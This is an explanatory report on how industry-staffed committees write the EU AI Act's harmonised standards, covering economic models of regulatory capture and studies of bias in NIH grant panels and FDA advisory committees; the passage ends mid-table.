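# Industry's role in writing the technical standards that AI products are certified against

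## How a standard written by private committees becomes a legal test for AI

A technical standard specifies how to design, test or document a product or process. Private organisations publish most standards, after engineers, companies and other interested parties have agreed on a text, and following them is usually voluntary. In the European Union, however, if a manufacturer follows a standard that the EU has recognised under a product law, authorities must presume that the product meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. Toys, lifts and medical devices have reached the European market this way for decades. The Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, extends this method to AI systems, including some that help decide who gets a job or a loan. AI companies take part in the committees that write the standards, and they will later have to show that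 their own products comply with the Act.

Suppose that a company with forty employees sells software that reads CVs, scores each applicant and gives the recruiter a ranked list. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment among the "high-risk" uses, which are subject to the Act's main requirements for AI systems. Under the Act, the company is the "provider". Articles 9 to 15 set general obligations, which EU lawyers call the essential requirements, on risk management, training data, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for the customer, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product.

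These obligations are broad. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 10 requires the provider to look for biases in its training data and address them, but neither gives a number. If the software shortlists 30 per cent of male applicants and 24 per cent of equally qualified women, the Act does not specify whether that gap is tolerable, how large a sample the company needs to measure it, or which of several competing statistical definitions of fairness to use. Someone has to settle these points before engineers can test the software.

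### From request to vote

Since 1985 the EU has largely left the technical specifications for products to standards bodies. Earlier directives included these specifications, and negotiations over a single product could drag on for years. Under the system known as the New Approach, legislation contains only the essential requirements and European standards bodies supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A standard that one of these bodies writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. For the AI Act, the work fell to CEN and CENELEC, two private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries.

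The Commission, the EU's executive, starts the process with a formal request, which takes effect only if the standards bodies accept it under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. It has issued two requests for the AI Act. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025. The Act did not yet exist, so the Commission based this request on its own legislative proposal. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request and matched the work to the final law. It covers Articles 9 to 15, Article 17 and Article 43 (on how to check a product), and divides them into ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, about ten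 weeks later. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last revised in October 2026.

A request from the Commission can leave important choices open. The standards must ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which repeats the Act's own adjective, and must require providers to select, declare and measure their own metrics. The standards are to include metrics with defined levels for particular kinds of system only "where justified". The Commission also did not request a standard specifically for CV screening. A committee that cannot foresee every use may offer a range of technical options, and the manufacturer then chooses among them for its own product. The forty-person company may well find that the finished standard gives a method for choosing a bias threshold but not the threshold itself.

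Working groups in JTC 21, the joint committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, draft, debate and revise the text. Experts join by applying to their own country's standards body, and staff of AI companies can apply like anyone else. Commission officials also attend. Seven of them had the status of observer and counsellor when the Commission answered the Ombudsman. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but do not draft or vote.

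Each national standards body also runs a mirror committee, which decides the country's position on a draft and how it will vote. An employee of an AI company can therefore work on the same text both as an expert in the European working group and as a member of the mirror committee.

So far one standard has completed this process, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The draft sent to CEN members for enquiry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is dated October 2025. During an enquiry the national bodies collect comments from any interested party, as the committee's secretariat told government delegates in the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). DIN (2026), the German national body, took comments until 20 April 2026 and sold copies of the draft from 149.80 euros. After an enquiry the working group reviews the comments,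 and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. They approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. This timetable was already hurried, as the technical boards of both organisations had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed up the AI standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

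### Assessment and citation

Following a standard brings a legal advantage under the AI Act only once the Commission cites it, by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of laws. Approval by the national bodies has no effect under the Act. When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286 in July 2026, the CV company could buy and follow it but gained no legal advantage from doing so.

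Before it cites a standard, the Commission compares the text with the Act and with its own request. For AI it has chosen to do this in-house, with officials of its AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The requirements should be coherent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. This review can have teeth. The Commission had already looked at an existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and judged it unsuitable for Article 17, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. (Risk under the Act means the probability and severity of harm.)

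The review is also limited. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that its job is to ensure legal certainty, and that it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical substance if the standards bodies have followed the correct procedure and the content matches the essential requirements. Whether the content matches is easy to judge when the law contains a number, but when it contains the word "appropriate", a lenient figure and a strict one can both look like a fair reading, and an official who prefers the strict one has little basis for insisting on it. If the Commission does find a standard inadequate, it can decline to cite it or write its own common specifications. After citation, governments and the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection.

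The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A week later, the Parliament's research service listed all the other requested standards as still under development.

### What the presumption is worth

The key rule is the presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standards, conformity assessment, certificates, registration* reproduces in its amended form. Authorities must presume that a high-risk system that conforms to a cited standard also conforms to the law, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". Following a standard on logging therefore creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on human oversight. Each harmonised standard has an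 Annex Z, which maps the standard's clauses to articles of the Act and must identify any gaps.

The presumption of conformity is less straightforward for EN 18286, which addresses Article 17. The first paragraph of Article 40 attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. A paragraph that legislators added in 2026 refers to a presumption of conformity for both sections, so they seem to have intended it to cover Article 17, though a litigant could use the difference between the two paragraphs to argue otherwise.

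The presumption shifts the burden of proof. The European Commission explains in its public answers on AI standards that public authorities then have to disprove conformity. Suppose a rejected applicant complains, and the national market surveillance authority (the office that polices products already on sale) investigates the CV software. If the company followed cited standards on data and accuracy, the authority has to show that the product still breaks the law. If it followed none, the company has to explain from first principles why its sample, fairness measure and 6-point gap were "appropriate", to officials who may never have seen that approach before.

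Harmonised standards are formally voluntary in the EU, and a provider may meet the essential requirements by any means that work. But a provider that doesn't use the standards has to devise, document and defend its own tests, and it won't know whether they suffice until somebody challenges them. A very large company can pay for that, but a company of forty people probably can't. Corporate customers will also tend to ask for the standard, since a recruiter's legal department finds it much easier to check for a reference number than to judge a provider's own argument. In a 2024 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice observed that companies may find any other route difficult because of the administrative trouble and the extra cost.

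### Who checks the product

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the requirements. Article 43 of the Act sets different procedures for different products (European Commission, *Article 43*). For CV screening, the provider does the whole check itself, under a procedure called "internal control". This is the only procedure the Act allows for recruitment software, whether or not the provider uses harmonised standards.

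Annex VI, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires three checks. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the essential requirements. It then verifies that its design process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale agree with that documentation. If all three checks succeed, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which can be digital for software. The CE mark on this product means that the company has assessed itself and found that it complies, although many buyers take the mark for official approval.

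No outsider has to examine the software before it goes on sale. This makes the content of the standard more important, because the standard is the only part of the check that the company did not write alone.

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, come under a different rule. By default, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose internal control instead. Under Article 43, the provider must go to a notified body if no harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available, or if it has applied a standard only in part. Where the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines the restricted part.

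At present no cited standard covers Articles 9 to 15, so a provider of face-recognition software could not use this exemption. It could once JTC 21 finishes its standards and the Commission cites them. A lax standard in this field would therefore weaken the requirements a product has to meet and also let its provider avoid an examiner's review.

AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it applies harmonised standards, but it can do so only if it also applies AI standards, or common specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. The Commission can extend the outside check to CV screening and the other high-risk uses that now rely on internal control. It would have to consider how well this self-assessment has worked and whether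 there are enough notified bodies to do the additional checks.

None of this binds the CV company yet. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but shortly before then Parliament and Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (official text of 8 July 2026, EUR-Lex), which delayed them. The obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, which include recruitment and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I. The reasons given in the preamble include the late arrival of standards from the private committees, missing guidance, and governments' slowness in setting up national authorities.

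Because of the delay, the high-risk obligations will never apply to the CV company's software if the company puts it on the market before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design afterwards. The exception is software intended for use by public authorities, which the company must bring into compliance by 2 August 2030.

### Two court rulings

For thirty years after 1985, the legal status of harmonised standards was unclear. Private associations wrote them and sold copies, yet products that met them enjoyed a legal presumption. The Court of Justice took up the question in *James Elliott Construction*, a case from Ireland. A builder had bought crushed stone for the foundations of a building in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, the floors and ceilings cracked, and the builder sued the supplier. The contract referred to a European standard for such stone, and the Irish Supreme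 Court asked whether the Court of Justice had authority to interpret a text written by a private body.

In October 2016 the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, because authorities use it to determine whether the presumption of conformity applies. The judges gave weight to the Commission's role in initiating the work, monitoring it in detail, and giving the result legal effect through publication. They also held that the presumption did not oblige the Irish court to find the stone fit for purpose under the contract. Likewise, a presumption of conformity with the AI Act would not by itself defeat a customer who sued the CV company over software that ranked people badly.

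This ruling is in some tension with the Commission's account of its own powers. The Court could treat the standard as law partly because a public institution steers the process. The Commission accepts a duty to monitor the process in detail, but describes the drafting as a private, market-driven activity whose technical content belongs to the standards bodies.

Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled for the groups. It held that the standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. In its 2025 request, the Commission therefore warned CEN and CENELEC that members of the public may ask for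 access to the AI standards.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions are not part of it. The Commission considers that it must refuse access to these documents because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. This reading of the ruling fits the Court's reasoning, which rested on legal effects that a draft does not have. But it means that people who want to influence a standard have no right to read the text until after the last vote.

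### The state of the art

Under Article 8 (European Commission, *Article 8*), high-risk systems must meet the requirements in the light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". That phrase ties the committee's work to the law more closely than any procedure does. Standards bodies use "state of the art" to mean something more modest than its everyday sense of the best that anyone can do. In its 2025 request, the European Commission defined it as "a developed stage of technical capability at a given time", which is based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience and which practitioners accept as good practice. Most of that wording comes from the common vocabulary of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The Commission added that the term need not include the latest research if it is still experimental or technically immature.

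There are good reasons for the modest definition. Nobody could build a product to a standard that changed with every new paper, and a regulator who demanded the best achievable result would shut out most small providers. For the CV company, a better method of detecting bias that a university group published last month probably does not yet count, while a weaker method that most sellers of recruitment software already use might. The definition depends on which methods are accepted, and the people who build and sell such systems have the most influence over that.

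The AI Act does not list good practices or name a panel to compile them. Its preamble, in the copy that accompanies Springlex's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), describes harmonised standards as "normally expected to reflect the state of the art". The reasoning is therefore circular, because the law measures a product against accepted practice, and people who work in the field write the standard that records what that practice is. Even if a company ignores the standard, an authority deciding what counts as good practice will probably consult it.

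The Commission defends industry's central role in this work by arguing that turning law into specifications requires highly technical people, and that private companies are the main users of the result. Both points are true. But the European Ombudsman observed when opening the inquiry that CEN and CENELEC will also have to make broader discretionary choices about how high-risk systems should be designed and used. One such choice is how wide a gap between men and women a CV filter may show. A statistician can measure the gap, but someone has to decide how much of it applicants must accept, and that decision will cost some sellers of CV filters more than others. Companies that must meet the standard are therefore helping to make decisions that affect their own costs.

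## What economic theory predicts when sellers write the standard

### From Stigler to a test for capture

"Regulatory capture" is the usual term for an industry steering a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler. His article *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. The article does not use the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

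Stigler's explanation depends on who has enough at stake to follow a policy closely. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year or more, but each consumer lost little and had no reason to study oil policy. The oil companies had a great deal at stake and could pay for lobbying and campaign contributions. Stigler argued that refiners preferred the quotas to $2.5 billion in cash, which would have been worth as much to them, because they would have had to share the cash with every new company that entered refining. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who may enter it.

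Standards committees face a similar imbalance. A rejected job applicant loses something if the standard for CV screening is lax, but is very unlikely to buy a draft and send in comments. A vendor whose testing budget depends on one clause has good reason to send an engineer to every meeting.

Stigler had limited evidence for his thesis. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railways ran longer hauls and so competed less with trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The pattern fits railway lobbying, but the regression doesn't measure anything the railways did. He also studied when states began to license barbers, dentists and other occupations, and conceded that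 those results were not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists "as a rule" as the most notable overclaim in Stigler's article.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require much stricter proof of capture. They define it as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards what the industry wants, because the industry intended that result and worked for it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is therefore not enough to prove capture. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who observed that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

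In their view, a researcher who claims capture should state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. For a standards committee, the test requires a public-interest benchmark, an industry interest that differs from it, and industry action that moved the standard's text.

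The benchmark has to be specific enough that someone could show it is wrong. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using what the legislature enacted. For AI standards, that means the essential requirements of the AI Act, though some of these are vague.

Suppose that an early draft requires vendors to test a CV filter on 2,000 applicants, and the final text requires only 200. The filter again shortlists 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. If it treated both groups alike, a test on 100 men and 100 women would still show a gap of 6 points or more about one time in three. With 1,000 of each, that would happen about once in 400 tests. The Act requires providers to look for biases, and a test on 200 people would often fail to distinguish this bias from chance. Vendors, however, save money on the smaller test and find fewer problems to fix. The example therefore has both a benchmark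 and a differing interest, but proof of capture would still need a record that vendors pressed for the lower number and that the committee changed the text as a result.

Without that record, other explanations remain open. Perhaps nobody on the committee knew how large a sample the test needed, in which case statisticians with no product to sell would have accepted 200 too. Or the committee may have copied the number from an older standard without reconsidering it. A cheaper test can also be a better one. If vendors submitted pairs of CVs that differed only in the applicant's sex, 200 cases might be as informative as 2,000 unpaired ones, and applicants would lose nothing from the smaller sample.

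Carpenter and Moss give an example of how easily researchers skip this step. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton-dust rule once they complied with it, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, broad public support or the difficulty of changing American law could equally explain why the rule stayed unchanged.

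They admit that their requirement of intent may lead researchers to miss real cases, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that none occurred. The risk of missing cases is greater for the AI standards because the Commission refuses public access to drafts and minutes, where most evidence of industry action would be.

Stigler worried about rules that keep competitors out, whereas Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make a rule weaker or cheaper to comply with than the law intended. They also call capture "weak" if the public is still better off with the rule than without it. A finding of weak capture is therefore a reason to repair a standard rather than abolish it.

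### Too low or too high

Economic models suggest that sellers who write a standard may make it too strict rather than too lax. In *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979), Leland studied markets in which buyers cannot judge quality before they buy. Buyers then pay a price that reflects average quality, sellers of good products with high costs drop out, and the average falls. A minimum standard can help by excluding the worst sellers. But Leland concluded that a profession or industry that sets its own minimum will probably set it too high, because the remaining sellers face less competition and can charge more, and they don't count the higher price as a cost.

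According to Healthcare Economist's summary of Leland's model, sellers who write their own standard are likely to set it either too high or too low. They may set it too low because they pay the whole cost of better quality but recover only what it adds to the price, which can be less than many buyers would gain.

These results depend on the assumptions. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Metzger assumed a different pattern in what suppliers could earn elsewhere and found that quality without a standard is not always too low and that licensing is not always desirable. *Regulation of Charlatans in High Skill Professions* concludes that when skills are scarce and in great demand, standards benefit producers and leave consumers worse off, which would explain why trade groups often lobby for high standards. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, by contrast, the seller picks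 the test for its own asset. Simple pass/fail tests then tend to dominate, and a social planner could improve the outcome by raising the pass mark.

AI companies compete with one another, so some may want a standard too strict for their rivals to meet. Each also needs its own product to pass.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company would welcome a rule that costs it money. Their model has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small competitors, each too small to influence the price. A new requirement raises everyone's costs. The small firms sell less at any given price, so the market price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant and demand for the product doesn't otherwise change, the price rises by

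rivals' extra cost per additional unit × S / (S + D),

where S is the number of extra units the small firms would supply if the price rose by one euro, and D is the number of units by which customers would cut their purchases. The dominant firm profits if this price rise exceeds the increase in its own average cost.

Suppose a testing clause adds €10 to the cost of each additional unit for the small firms and €3 to the dominant firm's average cost. If S and D are equal, the price rises by €5 and the dominant firm earns €2 more per unit. If all customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the price cannot rise and the dominant firm earns €3 less per unit. Salop and Scheffman give a mandatory product standard as an example of a requirement that might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the firm behind it.

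The model fits AI software imperfectly, because much of the cost of complying with an AI standard is probably fixed. A €300,000 testing programme costs €10,000 per customer for a vendor with 30 customers and €100 for a vendor with 3,000. The programme adds almost nothing to the cost of the next sale, so it gives the small vendor no reason to raise its price a little and stay in the market. The vendor is more likely to leave or never enter. Salop and Scheffman also allow for a rise in average costs large enough to drive out some small firms and deter others from entering.

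A rule with this effect may still be worth having. Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, gives American drug approval and the banking reforms of 2010 as examples, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Both were meant to improve safety, and both imposed costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. Many smaller banks closed or were sold after the reforms. If large AI companies gain from a strict standard, that alone doesn't make it bad for the public, and the benchmark is needed to judge whether it is.

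### Friendly forums and long waits

Companies may also be able to choose who judges their proposal. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, model this choice as a three-stage game. The sponsor of a technology picks a certifier, such as a standards body. The certifier examines the technology and may endorse it, reject it or ask for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A friendly certifier is more likely to endorse the technology, but users know that it is friendly and discount its approval. A tough certifier's approval persuades more users. A sponsor with an attractive technology can choose a friendly certifier and makes fewer concessions to users, but a sponsor with a weak technology needs a tougher certifier. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found that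 data on real standards bodies were consistent with this pattern.

In this model, sceptical users keep sponsors honest, but EU law weakens that check. Once a standard is cited, the presumption of conformity applies however friendly the committee was to the sponsor, so the Commission has to scrutinise the standard before citing it. AI companies also have less choice of forum than the model assumes, because the Commission gave this work to CEN and CENELEC. They can still develop a text in an international body first and then propose it to the European committee.

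Within a committee, the usual aim is consensus, which in practice allows a determined minority to hold up a text. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, treat this as a war of attrition (the journal version appeared in 2012). Two companies each propose a solution, and each knows only the quality of its own. Neither can pay the other to give way, and no compromise is possible. They wait until one concedes. If the winning proposal has quality q, its sponsor receives Wq and the loser receives Lq, where W is larger than L. The gap between winning and losing, which Farrell and Simcoe call vested interest, is

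v = (W − L) / L.

A company with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and in equilibrium the better proposal wins. The price is delay. A company with a proposal of quality q concedes at time

t(q) = (v / r) × [log μ − log K(q)],

where r is the rate at which the companies discount the future, μ is the average quality of proposals, and K(q) is the part of that average that comes from proposals better than q. For any given pair of proposals, the wait is proportional to v. If W is 6 and L is 4, v is 0.5. If W is 8 and L is 2, v is 3, and the committee takes six times as long to reach the same decision. Farrell and Simcoe find that with strong vested interests, a neutral participant who can break the deadlock may improve on waiting, at some cost in quality.

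Farrell and Simcoe's model is fairly favorable to industry committees, and it rests on assumptions that AI standards may not meet. It assumes that delay hurts both sides, since each prefers either proposal to no standard. But late standards have already helped to postpone the AI Act's high-risk obligations. A company that would rather not have those obligations gains from waiting, so its refusal to concede isn't evidence that its proposal is good. Willingness to wait can also depend on a firm's size. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, as Farrell and Simcoe note, so the process may favor large firms' proposals.

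The assumption that no compromise is possible also matters, because real committees often settle a dispute by including both sides' solutions as options. If the standard is meant to make devices work together, the devices may then not be fully compatible. In a safety standard, each seller can pick the option that its product already meets.

The users of a product don't take part in the model either. Farrell and Simcoe note in an appendix that the companies writing a standard want to keep as much of its value as they can, and that users, who would prefer the companies' shares to be small, are usually absent. "Better" in their result means a higher joint payoff for the companies. The people with the most to lose from a CV filter are often the applicants it rejects, who aren't even users, since the recruiter buys the software.

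### Five firms and a vote

A hypothetical example shows how the need for agreement can lower a safety standard. Five firms sell similar products, and their current practices score 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 on a ten-point safety scale. Each firm gains 2 from having any standard, because customers trust the product more or the law becomes clearer. Each loses 1 for every point it must improve to comply. A firm therefore accepts a standard up to 2 points above its own practice.

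| Current practice | Strictest standard the firm accepts if the gain is 2 | Strictest standard the firm accepts if the gain is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 |

If all five firms must agree, the strictest possible standard is 5. That is below the median firm's practice of 6, and four of the five firms would not have to change anything. The standard is this low because the weakest firm has a veto, not because anyone in this example lied, lobbied or hid a test result. If only four firms must agree, the limit rises to 7, and if three are enough, it rises to 8.

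The gain from having a standard matters as much as the voting rule. If it rises to 4, unanimity yields a standard of 7, because even the weakest firm, which is at 3, will accept a standard four points above its current level. If the gain falls to zero, unanimity leaves the standard at 3. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity should increase the gain, as should a credible threat that the Commission will write stricter common specifications if the committee fails. A belief that missing standards will bring another postponement reduces it.

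These figures are also only upper limits. No firm in the example benefits from strictness itself, so all five would accept a standard of 3 as readily as 5, and the standard will reach 5 only if somebody pushes for it.

Models like these can show which way an incentive pushes and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is in JTC 21 or any other committee. Doubling the gain and dropping one firm's veto each moved the limit from 5 to 7, so an observer who saw only the final standard could not tell which had happened. To measure the effect, a researcher would need to know each firm's practice, its cost of improving and the value it places on agreement. Firms also have to work through their national bodies in real votes, which makes measurement harder.

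The leading firm, at 9, may push for a higher standard. Suppose it also earns 0.2 for every point a rival has to climb, because rivals with higher costs compete less fiercely. A standard of 5 would make its rivals climb 2 points in total and earn it an extra 0.4, while a standard of 9 would make them climb 15 points and earn it an extra 3. It would not ask for 10, because that would cost it 1 and earn it only 0.8 more. If three votes are enough, it can get a standard of 8 with the support of the firms at 6 and 7. The firms at 3 and 5 would then have to spend more on compliance than the standard is worth to them, and might leave the market.

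If the law requires 8, the leader's self-interest has raised the standard to the public benchmark, and no capture has occurred. If 6 would have protected the public just as well, the other two points mainly protect the leader. The leader also cares which requirements make up the 8. It would prefer a clause requiring documents that its compliance department already produces to one that protects more job applicants but costs every vendor the same.

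## Measured studies of knowledge and bias in expert committees

The five firms in the voting example had interests but no special knowledge. Real companies have both, and people usually defend industry's place on standards committees by citing that knowledge.

### The argument for industry expertise

The strongest form of the argument for including industry has three premises. Firms know things about their products that regulators don't. Nobody can get that knowledge without the firms. And the knowledge improves a standard more than the firms' bias damages it. If all three are true, a committee without industry would write a worse standard, even for the people the standard is meant to protect.

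Firms plausibly know more than regulators about their products. A company that has run a CV filter for years has seen where it misreads foreign diplomas, what a bias test costs, and which tests a programmer can pass without making the product any fairer. Little of this knowledge is published in scientific journals. A regulator without it might well require a test that is expensive and useless.

The claim that nobody can get the knowledge without the firms justifies giving them seats on the committee only if academics, former employees and hired consultants could not supply it, and neither could company engineers who give evidence but do not draft or vote. A defender of the seats could reply that an engineer who helps to draft will notice mistakes that a witness, who answers only the questions asked, would not raise.

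Finding out whether the gain exceeds the bias requires measuring both. Researchers can do this only in the rare cases where they can see who had an interest in a decision and how good the decision turned out to be.

### Grant panels at the National Institutes of Health

*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measures reviewers' knowledge and bias at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of working scientists score grant applications, and NIH funds them almost entirely in order of score. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

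Rejected projects normally leave no result to judge. But applicants for these grants often submit research that is nearly finished, and publish it even if NIH turns them down. Li therefore matched application titles to papers published too soon after the review for the grant money to have affected them, and measured quality by those papers' citations.

Strong scientists also get more citations from reviewers, so a simple comparison would not separate merit from favouritism. To separate them, Li used the difference between "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary members, who have similar scientific records but less influence. If two applicants at the same meeting are each cited by two reviewers, but one applicant's reviewers are both permanent and the other's are both temporary, a difference in their success should reflect the reviewers' influence rather than the quality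 of the science.

In Li's 2013 draft, each additional permanent member close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality would. The close reviewers were also better judges of quality, as funding tracked quality more than 50 per cent more closely for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member. If the committees had treated these applicants like strangers, the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. The published article concludes cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias.

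This is the best measured support for the expertise argument, and Li's model helps show how far that support extends. In the model, a reviewer knows more than the committee about a project and gets a private benefit if the committee funds it. The committee knows about this benefit and decides whether to follow the reviewer's advice. As an invented example, suppose a project's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10, the reviewer sees it exactly, and the committee could always spend the money on something worth 6.

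| Reviewer's private benefit | Reviewer recommends projects above | Committee's average result if it follows the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.0 |

Advice from a moderately biased expert still helps the committee, which can get 6.6 with it and 6 without it. At a private benefit of 4, the advice adds nothing, and above 4 the committee does better to ignore it. The last row applies only if the committee cannot ignore the advice, for example because the advisers are the committee.

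An NIH panel has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, and its score is the average of all their votes, so one enthusiastic member has little effect on it. But if sellers dominate a standards committee, the people who benefit privately also make the decision. The national bodies, when they vote, and the Commission, when it reviews the standard before citation, then have to supply the scepticism that the committee supplies in Li's study.

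A vendor's engineer on a standards committee probably also has more to gain privately than a reviewer does. A reviewer who favours neurotoxicology hopes the field will get more attention, while the engineer may be writing a rule that the engineer's own product must pass. AI standards also have no equivalent of citation counts for checking later whether the committee chose well.

Even for grants, the direction of the bias is not settled. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment at a leading research university, randomly assigning evaluators to proposals to create 2,130 pairs. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) reports that experimental evidence of this kind has shown evaluators to be harsher on work close to their own. A reviewer who works in the applicant's area can be an ally or a rival. According to the American Economic Association's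 *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li also warned that favouritism can do damage that does not show up in the average. A student from a rural institution who sees a field as clubby may never enter it, and so never submit an application that could be counted.

### Money and votes on drug committees

The bias in Li's study was intellectual. The committees best studied for financial interests are those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on drugs. Outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve, and some of them have consulted for its manufacturer or own shares in a competitor. Studies of these committees can show whether financial ties and votes are correlated, but they cannot show whether the experts with ties also knew more, because they have no independent measure of the right vote.

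For *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, Lurie and colleagues (2006) read the transcripts of 221 FDA advisory committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. They worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At least one voting participant declared a financial conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but members stepped aside in only about 1 per cent of cases.

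Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a product, and 34 of those votes were unanimous, so they could not show differences between members. The broadest comparison covered 23 meetings. In those, members with any tie were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as members without one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.17). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 untied members supported a drug, about 66 of 100 tied members would.

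Oddly, ties to a competitor were associated with votes for the drug (a ratio of 1.20), whereas ties to the drug's own maker showed no clear effect (0.74, with an interval from 0.39 to 1.39). The second figure is based on only 11 meetings, so there could still be a substantial bias in either direction. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the worst conflicts of interest involving the maker, or that a tie to any company may indicate a generally favourable attitude to industry.

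A recount of the votes without the conflicted members lowered support for the drug at 31 meetings, raised it at 8 and left it the same at 4, and the majority did not change at any of them. Conflicted members' votes can still decide an outcome, as they did at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the study period. There, 93 per cent of the votes from people who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, against 56 per cent of the other votes. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market.

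A much larger study, *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), separated experts tied to one company from experts tied to several. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Such results are easier to understand if we again assume that 60 per cent of members without ties vote for the drug's sponsor.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | Share in favour if 60% of untied members are |
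|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 64% |
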